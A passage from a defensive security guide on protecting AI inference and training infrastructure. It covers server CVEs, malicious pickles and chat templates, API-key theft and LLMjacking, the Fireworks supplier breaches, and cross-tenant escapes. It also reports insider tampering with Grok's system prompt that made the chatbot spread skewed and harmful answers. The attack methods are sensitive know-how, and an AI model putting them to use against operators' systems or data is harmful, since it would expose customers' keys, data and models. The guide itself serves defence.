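| vLLM | CVE-2026-115912, CVE-2026-115915 | Running code through requests or images | 0.32.0 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060, CVE-2026-3989 | Running code through pickle | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-7302, CVE-2026-7304 | Running code, writing files | No patch on 18 May 2026 |
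| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Running code through an internal socket | No patch on 16 July 2026 |
| SGLang | Six flaws, including CVE-2026-15978 | Running code, copying keys and weights | No patch on 30 July 2026 |
| Triton | CVE-2025-23316 | Running code | 25.08 |
| Triton | CVE-2026-24207 | Skipping authentication | 26.03 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Reading memory | 0.17.1 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-5757 | Reading memory | No patch on 22 April 2026 |

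For vLLM, these dates and versions mean running 0.32.0 or later. An old fix may not be enough. vLLM's fix for CVE-2025-62164 was incomplete, and NixOS records that until version 0.26.0 an attacker could get around it by sending several pieces of data at once. CVE-2026-115912 let a request reach pickle even when the operator had turned off the setting for insecure data formats, but only with an unusual cache configuration.

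Triton operators need a newer version than the 2025 fix in the table, which comes from AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026), issued on 9 September, lists versions up to 26.06 as affected by further flaws.

SGLang is the hardest to secure by updating. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15971* lists every version up to 0.5.15 as affected by one of the July flaws. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* reports a patch for the backup feature, but this contradicts CERT/CC's July notice, so operators should check the release notes. Until they have a confirmed fix, CERT/CC advises them to keep SGLang off untrusted networks, disable unused functions and set SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to "false". That setting controls whether SGLang's processes use pickle to exchange data, and it was still on by default in July.

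The number of published flaws is a poor guide to a server's safety. vuln.today lists 113 for vLLM, but many of the recent ones only crash the server, and a popular program attracts more researchers. How quickly developers release fixes probably matters more to an operator, and vLLM's developers released them faster than SGLang's in 2026.

### Model files and datasets that act as programs

Researchers have long saved model weights with pickle, and loading a pickle file runs whatever instructions it contains. SGLang had this problem when it updated a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. According to CERT/CC, SGLang could fall back to loading weights in the older .bin format as an unrestricted pickle. A company that normally uses a safer format is still exposed if its server silently accepts the old one.

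A model's repository may also contain Python code, because new designs often need functions that the inference server doesn't have yet. vLLM runs this code if the operator turns on the trust_remote_code setting. With the setting on, versions before 0.31.0 let a request choose which revision of the code to load, so an attacker who could add a revision to the repository could run their own program on the server. Turning the setting off blocks that route, but other flaws let attackers get around vLLM's checks on model code. Before version 0.22.0, one check used a kind of Python statement that the interpreter skips in its optimised mode, so a malicious model could run code in that mode, as NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records.

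Operators often try to limit this risk by pinning, or naming the exact revision of a model to load. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-47155 vLLM*, vLLM versions before 0.22.0 did not apply the pin to everything they loaded, so a pinned deployment could still fetch newer code or files. It is safer to download a model once, inspect it, and then load it from the company's own storage onto an inference server that cannot reach the public site.

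Chat templates are a less obvious way in, and someone who checks only a model's weights would miss a malicious one. A chat template is a short piece of text, stored with the model, that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. It can contain conditions and loops, so the server has to evaluate it. SGLang evaluated templates without a sandbox (a restricted environment), and Snyk warns that a malicious template could therefore run code on the server.

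Datasets carry similar risks. A dataset may come with a loading script that downloads the files, unpacks them and arranges them into rows. Some data libraries run that script on the user's machine. Rows can also contain pickled objects, and configuration files can contain templates. Attackers used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026.

An EPS image can contain a program because the format is based on PostScript, a programming language for describing pages. Before version 0.32.0, vLLM let its image library choose a decoder based on a file's contents rather than its label. An attacker could label an EPS file as a PNG, and the library would still pass it to Ghostscript, a program that executes PostScript. This led to code execution only if the machine had a vulnerable version of Ghostscript. vuln.today also notes that the reported test covered the image loader,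 not a complete request over the network.

### Safer formats and isolated workers

The simplest defence against pickled weights is a file format that stores only data, not instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of each array's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loader reads the list and copies the numbers into memory. For messages between processes, CERT/CC recommends formats such as JSON or msgpack, which also hold only data. Datasets can be stored as plain tables, such as CSV or Parquet files, and the company can keep any processing code in its own repository, where staff can review it.

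These formats don't remove every risk. Ollama leaked memory because its loader didn't check the sizes stated in files in GGUF, a model format that also stores numbers and descriptions. A safetensors file may sit beside a malicious template or Python file in the same repository. The weights may come from a model trained to misbehave, which no file format can prevent. Converting an old pickled model to safetensors still requires loading the pickle once, which is the most dangerous step.

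That step should run in an isolated worker, a container or virtual machine that is deleted after one job. The worker should get a read-only copy of its input and one place to write its output, but no provider keys, network connection or access to the Docker socket. If a file contains a program, the program can then reach little else.

The worker can still damage or copy the data it holds, so giving it less data limits the harm. If each worker in the example deployment receives all 400 GB of fine-tuning data, a malicious file could expose all of it. With 10 GB batches, the same file would reach a fortieth of the data and would have no network connection to send it out.

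Isolation also depends on the format in which the worker returns its results. If it returns a pickle, the program that opens the file will run any instructions an attacker has put there, which lets the attack into the main system. The worker should return results in a data-only format, and the receiving program should check their size and structure. A container shares the machine's operating system kernel (its core program) with other containers, and a kernel bug may let a program escape. A virtual machine gives stronger separation but is somewhat slower and less convenient. Neither would stop a worker from subtly changing the training data it returns, so a company should keep the originals and compare samples against them.

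### Controls, in order

The order below puts first the controls that would have stopped the intruders earliest. Microsoft recommends versions of most of them.

1. **Make management interfaces private.** Only staff on a protected network should reach Kestra's workflow editor, RAGFlow's settings or LiteLLM's tool-testing feature. This would have stopped a stranger from creating the Kestra workflow, and probably from entering the other two systems. The LiteLLM gateway still has to accept model requests, so a proxy in front of it should pass those and refuse everything else. This control comes before patching because it works against flaws that nobody has fixed, including SGLang's.

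2. **Install security updates promptly.** Updates would have blocked the likely entry into LiteLLM and Kestra, if the fixes came out before the intrusions. In the RAGFlow case nobody knows which flaw the intruders used, so the benefit is less certain. The operator should also update the libraries underneath, because a flaw in Starlette weakened the login check in LiteLLM and the key check in vLLM.

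3. **Keep secrets out of process environments.** A managed secret store hands each credential to a program when it needs one. With no secrets in the environment, the first theft at the LiteLLM gateway would have found nothing useful, and the Kestra intruders would have gained little from reading other containers' settings. An intruder running code inside the gateway could still ask the secret store for a key, but the store can record that request. This control wouldn't have stopped the RAGFlow hook, which copied keys as customers entered them.

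4. **Restrict the database account.** The gateway's account should be able to read only the tables it needs, and the database should accept connections only from the gateway. This would have limited the LiteLLM intruders' search of the database without fully stopping it, because the gateway legitimately reads model settings and virtual keys. The main benefit is to protect other data in the same database, such as a prompt log that the gateway writes but doesn't need to read.

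5. **Lock down the containers.** RAGFlow's application files should be read-only while it runs, which would have prevented the intruders from changing the start-up code to load their hook. Kestra's worker should have no access to the Docker socket, which would have protected the neighbouring containers' secrets. Kestra may then need a separate machine on which to start container jobs.

6. **Deny egress by default.** Each server should be able to connect only to the destinations it needs, such as named model providers. This would have blocked the stolen keys on their way out of LiteLLM and RAGFlow, as well as the download of the Kestra miner. A list of known bad addresses is weaker, because the LiteLLM intruders used a domain name that evaded reputation checks. The rules must also cover domain lookups, since an intruder can hide small amounts of data in the names a server looks up. They would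 not have stopped the Kestra intruders from leaving results in Kestra's own store and collecting them through its interface, which is one more reason to make that interface private first.

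## Controlling keys and suppliers

Keeping ports private and installing software updates promptly doesn't stop someone who has a working key. The server gives anyone who sends the key the owner's permissions, and the audit log records a thief's requests under the owner's name.

In October 2026, an intruder used a supplier's credentials to read a cloud environment that Uber had built to share data with that supplier. *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026) reports that the theft exposed licence images and personal data, and that the valid logins raised no alerts. The supplier was Fireworks AI, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

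A thief still differs from the key's owner in ways such as location, software and working hours. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) describes two stolen keys that a supplier had used heavily from its own servers. The thief's first call came from a home internet address, so a rule that accepted the keys only from the supplier's addresses would have blocked it. The rule would not stop an intruder working from inside the supplier's network. In one campaign described in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attackers' traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate.

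### Where keys leak

Developers often put a key into source code while testing. Version-control software keeps old copies of files, so the key stays in the history even after it is deleted from the current code. Leaking a key for a code-sharing site can be as costly as leaking a key for a model. In April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense.

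Container environments and gateways also leak keys, as the Kestra and LiteLLM intrusions showed. Services that evaluate or monitor models are a less obvious risk. They call their customers' models to test them, so they often store provider keys for many companies, and a single break-in can expose all of those keys. After a break-in in May 2026, Braintrust, which helps companies monitor AI models, asked every customer to replace the keys stored with it.

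People also paste keys into chats and support emails, and coding agents copy them into traces, the step-by-step records of their work. A company that searches only its code for keys will miss these.

Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and added three more by 3 November. According to the public reports, intruders searched for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. The incidents did not all have the same cause. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced theirs to stolen credentials, while Railway blamed its build system and Warp blamed a supplier. Zeabur is closing down because of the breach.

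A company can also unknowingly install the thief's code itself. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP got malicious code into LiteLLM, a gateway that companies install. Such code has the gateway's permissions even if outsiders can't reach the gateway. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that Mercor, which collects training data, confirmed that the attack exposed data it was gathering for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Waiting a few days before installing a new release gives others time to spot malicious code, but it delays security fixes. An operator could reasonably delay installing routine releases and install urgent fixes at once, after checking that they come from the developers.

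Some supplier access involves no key that the customer could find or replace. In Amazon's cloud, a customer can create a role, which is a set of permissions, and let a supplier's account use it. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder with credentials from an account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, used such roles to enter several customers' accounts, collect secrets and read stored files. An inventory of keys therefore has to include every role that an outside account can use.

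### The Fireworks breaches

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, found an outsider using its internal credentials. It has not said how the outsider got them. In its first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company said the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. The variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

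On 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists invoices and payment history among the losses. The intruder had also taken secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited set of accounts. Fireworks had made its earlier "no evidence" statement before the investigation was finished, so a customer would have been wrong to take it as an all-clear.

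The update also disclosed a second breach. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own workload and obtained more customer data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes the stolen datasets and weights to this second breach, while Claims Journal and David attribute them to the first.

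The timeline below combines these reports with Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the company's advisory to its customers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds an outsider using its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses stolen credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 23 October | Attackers break into a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks machines |
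| 24 October | The attackers reach Fireworks' development machines and get more customer data |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data, which Notion finds to be synthetic test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have accessed customer data |
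| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data the intruders took |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers, and Fireworks publishes its update |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |

Notion's advisory does not link its loss to either breach, though the timing suggests the second. If so, Notion waited nine days for the first notice, 13 days to learn that customer data might be involved and 15 days for the final dataset. If its data was taken in the first breach, the second notice came 31 days after Fireworks discovered the intruder.

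Notion was right to disconnect from Fireworks after a notice that seemed to concern only test data. A company that took the notice at face value would have kept sending chats to Fireworks for at least three more days. The deletion on 4 November was less useful because it could not retrieve what the intruders already had, and it risked destroying evidence. A copy of the affected dataset survived, since Fireworks could still supply it on 8 November, but a customer in this position should ask its supplier to preserve logs and affected files before deleting anything.

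The stolen data included chat transcripts that Notion had analysed for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use AI, and, according to Cornelißen, material that customers had volunteered for training experiments. Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion's investigation found that the Fireworks services it used had kept some. Fireworks says in its own update that its inference service does not retain data by default and was not affected. These statements could both be true if the data came from another service or a changed setting. Cornelißen concludes that zero retention is a contractual promise that no technical barrier enforces.

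At a third customer, the coding company Cursor, a limited key gave an attacker a way into other systems. *An update on our recent security incident* explains that Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket of coding-agent traces. An attacker obtained the key and copied data from the bucket. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and a few contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's business tools, which held archived source code, support emails and more credentials.

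One of those credentials let the attacker replace copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension store on 29 October. The malicious copies stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received them. Read-only access had prevented the attacker from changing the traces but not from copying them, and the copied text contained the next set of keys.

### What a bill reveals

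Many of these thieves wanted access to models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, describes several such cases from that year. Greig quotes its figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. These are the largest losses, so they don't indicate what a typical theft costs. After the break-in at OpenCode, a coding service, individual users reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars.

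Resale makes key theft profitable. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that a service called Jet Night sells unlimited model use for about $60 a month, and that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

The two keys that Read and McCarthy followed show how much can happen before the bill rises. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested both keys with one call each, during a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. For days afterwards, each key received only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Four days after the first test, the thieves tried one key on many models, then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before the owner's side shut the key off.

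At the example deployment, 120 extra calls would be 0.006% of a day's 2 million requests. The flood, at 640,000 calls a day, would raise total traffic by only 32%, which staff might mistake for a busy day. It would be easier to spot if the company counted each key's requests separately. With 100 keys, the average key handles 20,000 requests a day, so the flood would be 32 times a key's normal use.

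Copying data costs far less than running a model. If the cloud provider charges 9 cents per gigabyte leaving its network, copying the example deployment's 140 GB model adds $12.60 to the bill, and copying all 900 GB adds $81. Billing alerts therefore help detect LLMjacking but are nearly useless against data theft. To detect data theft, the owner needs a record of who read each file.

Stolen computing power can also go unnoticed on a bill. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, ran open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this kept the group's prompts away from monitoring by commercial AI services. The victims had to rely on their own security systems to detect the activity. UNC6508 has targeted universities and medical research centres, where heavy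 computing is normal, and some of its earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

If a group like this uses GPUs that the victim has already paid for, the bill may not change. The victim can still look for running models that belong to no approved project. Ticong advises tracing unusual computing activity to a known owner and, after finding a stolen account, looking for servers and scheduled jobs the account created, because changing the password doesn't remove them.

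### Issuing and replacing keys

A leaked key can't be used once it has expired, so short-lived keys are safer. A program can prove its identity to the cloud platform it runs on and receive a token that lasts an hour. It can request another when that one expires, so its settings don't need to contain a permanent key. In the case above, a one-day key would have expired before the flood began on the fourth day.

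Short lifetimes work less well against copying. An hour is long enough to test a key or, at one gigabit per second, to copy the example deployment's model three times. An intruder who still controls the machine can also keep requesting new tokens. If a model provider offers only long-lived keys, the company should keep them in a secret store, let only the gateway use them, and replace them on a schedule.

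Each team or supplier should have its own key, with access only to the models and regions it needs. The flooded key allowed global routing, which spread the calls across regions, so the cloud provider slowed only about 6% of them. A key limited to one region would probably have hit that region's limits much sooner. Separate keys also let an organization cut off one team or supplier without stopping the others.

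A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key. Suppose the example deployment spends $10,000 a day with outside providers through its 100 keys, an average of $100 each. With a daily limit of $300 per key, someone who steals one key can spend at most $300 a day. Someone who copies all 100 from the gateway's database can spend $30,000 a day, so the company also needs a limit on its whole account with each provider. The limits should count free use too, since METR's stolen key produced no bill.

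Replacing a key, known as rotation, sounds simple until nobody remembers which programs use it. A company can find out by rehearsing:

1. Use recent logs to list every program and supplier that uses the key.
2. Create a new key with the same permissions and put it in the secret store.
3. Switch the programs over and confirm that their requests use the new key.
4. Disable the old key, but don't delete it yet, and watch for failures for a day.
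5. Delete the old key, then write down how long the work took and what broke.

After a real theft, the company should disable the stolen key first, even though some programs will stop. Managers will know from the rehearsal how long the outage is likely to last, which makes that decision easier at night or over a weekend. Staff also need to look for keys the intruder created, since those will still work after the stolen one is replaced. Cursor went further and replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, starting with the riskiest of those it knew were exposed. It also shut down more services than the evidence required, which temporarily disrupted some features for customers.

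### Sending suppliers less

How much a supplier breach exposes depends largely on what data the customer sent to the supplier. OpenAI used a supplier called Mixpanel to analyse visits to its developer website. In November 2025, an attacker exported data from Mixpanel that included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The data contained no chats. It also contained no passwords or API keys, so criminals could not use it to log in, though they could use it to write convincing fake emails.

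Braintrust's customers had given the company their keys. TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* reports that the company knew of one affected customer and had found no evidence of wider exposure, but still asked every customer to replace their keys. That was sensible, because a customer can replace a key in an afternoon, while an investigation may take weeks to show whether anyone stole it.

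Before sending data to a supplier, a company should remove credentials and personal details that the supplier doesn't need. Automatic filters will miss some, so the company should also send fewer records and delete them sooner. If the example deployment sends its whole 30-day prompt log to an evaluation service, a breach there could expose 360 GB. If it instead sends a random 1% of each day's conversations and deletes them after a week, the service never holds more than 0.84 GB, about 1/430 as much. The smaller sample may miss rare faults in the model, but engineers can send extra examples when they investigate a problem.

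Customers have to delete old data from their own storage too. The intruder found Cursor's old traces in a bucket that Cursor ran, so deleting Fireworks' copies would not have helped. A shared bucket should hold only the current batch, and the supplier's key should work only from the supplier's network addresses and expire when the project ends.

A company can adapt Dragos's method to learn which supplier has leaked data. It puts a different fake key in the data it sends to each supplier, so an attempt to use one of the keys points to the supplier that held it. The absence of any attempt is little evidence that no data leaked, because a thief may have copied the data without testing the keys.

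The list of suppliers should include tools that employees connect on their own. Intelligibberish describes how attackers entered the web-hosting company Vercel after breaking into Context.ai, an AI productivity tool that one Vercel employee used. The attackers took over the employee's Google Workspace account with stolen access tokens. Administrators can require approval before an outside tool connects to a work account.

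### What to put in the contract

Fireworks discovered the intruder on 6 October, somebody read Uber's data on the 7th, and Fireworks told Uber on the 9th. Many suppliers take longer than three days, but a warning on the first day might have let Uber cut the connection before the theft. A contract should therefore require notice within 24 hours of a suspected intrusion, sent to an address that someone monitors around the clock.

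Suppliers may object that early warnings are often incomplete or wrong, as the first notice to Notion was. But a customer that has rehearsed the disconnection and has another supplier ready loses one service for a few hours in a false alarm, while it may have its data stolen if a real warning comes late. In the contract, the customer can ask for two messages, an immediate one listing the connections to cut and a later one describing what the intruder took.

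The supplier should also have to keep logs of access to the customer's data and, after an incident, hand over the relevant entries and a copy of any affected files. Notion could not tell which customers to contact until Fireworks gave it the final dataset on 8 November. OpenAI received the affected dataset from Mixpanel on 25 November 2025, 16 days after Mixpanel noticed the attacker. A customer can shorten this wait by keeping its own record of what it sent and when.

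Retention terms need more detail than "zero data retention". They should specify which services they cover and whether they include logs, backups and evaluation jobs, and they should ban customer data from development machines. They should also list the supplier's own suppliers, because the attackers in the second Fireworks breach came in through a company that Fireworks' customers may never have heard of. Large customers can ask for an audit of compliance with these terms, but small ones often have to accept a standard contract, so their main protection is to limit what they send and be able to disconnect quickly.

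## Limiting what staff and jobs can read

Companies tend to grant too many permissions because a missing permission stops someone's work at once, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until a breach. In July 2026, for example, the intruders at Hugging Face found a shared credential with more access than it needed.

### Who needs to read what

Most people who run an AI backend don't need to read what it holds. A platform engineer can restart an inference server, add GPUs or install an update without opening a prompt or copying the weights. The server's account has to load the weights, and the gateway's account has to write the prompt log, but neither needs access to the fine-tuning data.

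Suppose 40 people work with the backend at the example deployment, and the company has granted permissions whenever someone asked. The table shows this standing access, which people hold all the time, and the access that replaces it, which they must request for a stated purpose and a limited time.

| Role | People | Prompt log | Fine-tuning data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | 14 | Standing → one conversation, on approval | None | None |
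| Platform engineers | 10 | Standing → prompts from one fault, on approval | Standing → none | Standing → none |
| Researchers | 8 | Standing → none | Standing → one dataset, on approval | Standing → one model, on approval |
| Data engineers | 5 | Standing → none | Standing → one batch, on approval | None |
| Analysts | 3 | Standing → totals without text | None | None |

At first, all 40 people can read the prompt log, 23 can read the fine-tuning data and 18 can read the weights. Those 81 permissions are each open 168 hours a week, for a total of 13,608 hours. If access instead requires temporary approval, a typical week might include 20 one-hour approvals for support staff, three four-hour approvals for platform engineers, five eight-hour approvals for data engineers, and, for researchers, eight eight-hour approvals for data and two four-hour approvals for weights. These total 144 hours,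 about 1% of the original figure. A thief who steals one employee's login at a random moment could always read the prompt log under the original permissions, but would now have about a 1 in 200 chance. The thief could still wait for an approval or request one in the employee's name.

Thirty-eight requests a week are enough for approvers to start clicking "yes" without reading. The company can automatically approve support requests that match an open complaint and unlock only that conversation, which leaves 18 a week for a person to judge. It also needs an emergency account for nights when no approver answers, with an alert to several people whenever somebody uses it.

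Time limits do little to stop an approved person from copying the weights, since they could copy the model a dozen times in four hours. Researchers mostly need to run the model, so they can work on a machine that holds the weights but can't send files out.

The company also has to check what each role permits. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that ready-made roles often include more permissions than people need. It recommends custom roles, such as one that lets someone send requests to a model but not change its settings. It also distinguishes access to a single resource from access to a whole project, which covers every resource in the project.

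A role can also grant more access than its name suggests. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), written for the security company XM Cyber, describes an example in Google's hosted version of Ray. Someone with the read-only "Viewer" role could click a link in the web console and get a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. From there, they could take the credentials of the cluster's own account and use them to read and write the project's storage. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

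### What a training job can reach

A training job runs whatever code the customer gives it, so a firewall or a check for malicious requests can't distinguish a hostile job from a useful one. Because the job has to read data, the cloud platform gives it an identity with its own permissions. Anyone allowed to start a job can use those permissions, even to read files they couldn't open themselves.

For *ModeLeak* (November 2024), Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, packaged its own program as a training job on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. The team found that the job ran as a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages for the customer. This account could read, write, create and delete every storage bucket in the project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The researchers had needed only permission to create a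 job.

In their second test, they altered a model so that it would open a connection to them when it started, then deployed it as a data scientist might deploy a model from a public site. The account it ran under had read-only access, but that was enough to download every other model deployed in the project. They also copied the adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning produces, although the console had greyed out the export button for those models.

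Google fixed both issues, but the broad default behind the first one remains. Training jobs run as the same service agent unless the customer chooses another account, according to Google Cloud's documentation, which now calls the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Shparaga and Hasson reached the project's storage through that agent more than a year after the first report.

AI agents hosted on the platform had a similar default. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) found that an agent's identity could read every bucket in the customer's project. Google responded by revising its documentation and advising customers to supply their own service account. This is a reasonable response for customers who read the documentation, but everyone else keeps the broad permissions.

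To narrow a job's access, the customer creates an account with only the permissions that kind of job needs, then specifies that account when starting the job. Suppose a fine-tuning job at the example deployment needs the 140 GB model and a 20 GB dataset. Under a project-wide identity, a hostile job could read all 900 GB. With its own account, it could read only those 160 GB and could not read the prompt log. The customer must also restrict which accounts each user may attach to a job, or a hostile user will choose the one with the broadest access.

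Custom accounts have some limits, according to Google's documentation. Each service allows at most 20 of them per project and region, so a company can't create one for every job. Batch inference, which runs a model over a large file of inputs, still reads storage through the default agent even if the customer has chosen another account. Separate projects for testing, training and production help with both problems, because a default identity in one project has no automatic access to the others. Separation also makes the audit log easier to interpret. When all jobs share an identity, the log of file reads may show only that identity and not the person who wrote the code.

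### Isolation between customers

Customers on a hosted platform run their own code, often on shared machines. In 2024 Wiz got past the separation between customers at SAP AI Core, a hosted AI service, after doing the same at Hugging Face and Replicate. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* quotes Wiz's explanation that letting users run models "is equivalent to executing arbitrary code". SAP fixed the flaws, and according to Wiz's *SAPwned* no customer data was compromised.

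Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. A privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could make the helper load the attacker's code. The attacker then had full control of the host, including the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz therefore recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as virtual machines. Scanning for open ports would not have revealed the risk, since the attack arrives inside a container image. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

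An attacker may not need to share a machine with the victim. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (June 2026) describes a weakness in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If a customer didn't choose a bucket for the upload, the software generated a name from the project's ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who guessed the name could create the bucket first. The software checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it sent the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

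In Unit 42's test, an automatic function replaced the uploaded file after 1.4 seconds, before Google's service collected it at about 2.5 seconds. The replacement was a pickle file that ran the researchers' code when the customer deployed the model. That code stole a credential with read access to the customer's other deployed models. The 2024 research had led to the same kind of access through an account of the same name, so Google's earlier fix seems not to have blocked it permanently.

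Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. The Hacker News (2026) advises customers to look for old versions in notebooks and automated pipelines as well as production systems, because the faulty code runs on the customer's side. An earlier flaw of the same type, in the platform's experiment-tracking tool, needed no action from customers, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026).

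The widest failure was in Azure Cosmos DB, a database service where Microsoft's own services, including Copilot, store data. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* (July 2026) reports that the company's researchers escaped from the part of Cosmos DB that runs customers' queries and found a signing key that could open any customer's database. Databases that customers had closed to the public internet were also exposed, because the compromised component enforced that restriction.

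Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of the report in November 2025, but took until July 2026 to finish replacing the underlying design. It says an extensive review of its access logs found only the researchers' own activity, but customers can't repeat that review. None of these reports describes a theft by criminals. Customers can ask their provider how it separates tenants, choose virtual machines or dedicated hosts over shared containers, and keep their most sensitive data elsewhere.

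### Changes made by insiders

Staff who can change a system can do damage without copying anything. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed it.

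That May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which says that the existing review process "was circumvented". xAI didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own, a measure that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports too.

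Two-person approval won't stop an engineer who is willing and able to bypass it, so the deployment system must reject any change that a second person hasn't approved, and no engineer should be able to edit the live prompt directly. A separate program can compare the running prompt with the approved one every minute and raise an alert if they differ. The example deployment handles about 1,400 requests a minute, so with this check an unauthorised prompt would affect roughly that many answers before the alert.

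Approval doesn't catch honest mistakes that both people miss. In July 2025, an ordinary update reactivated old instructions and Grok posted antisemitic messages. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Users could read the February change in the prompt itself, and the two later changes produced strange answers in public. A subtle change to weights or training data might never produce an answer that anyone questions. A company can detect such a change with a hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. When training finishes, a signing service computes the model's hash and signs it with a private key. The inference server recomputes the hash before loading the file and doesn't start if the signature doesn't match. Hashing the example deployment's model takes 70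 seconds at 2 GB per second. For a dataset, the company signs a list of every file's hash, so the check also detects missing or added files.

The signature has to be checked before the file is loaded, because a malicious pickle can run code as it loads. In the upload attack on Vertex AI, a check before loading would have exposed the swapped file, but a check afterward would have been too late. Training jobs and the engineers who submit them also must not have access to the signing key, or they could change the weights and sign the result. A signature only shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, so if an insider alters the data before training, the company will sign a tampered model.

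### Systems whose operators cannot read requests

Someone can always change the permissions, so some newer designs try to remove the operator's ability to read requests altogether. They use confidential computing, which processes data in memory that the hardware shields from the machine's administrators. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. A customer's device checks the attestation and sends its data only if the software is a trusted version.

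Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that a phone can't handle itself. The phone encrypts each request for particular servers whose software appears in a public log, so outside researchers can inspect what those servers run. The servers have no remote command line for engineers, send out only log entries that Apple defined in advance, and delete the request after answering. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 and made a similar promise for Gemini models running on its own chips.

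Other companies can build something comparable with NVIDIA GPUs from the H100 onward. A protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor exchanges encrypted data with the GPU, and both chips supply attestations. A model's owner can also protect weights on rented machines this way, by releasing the decryption key only after checking the attestations.

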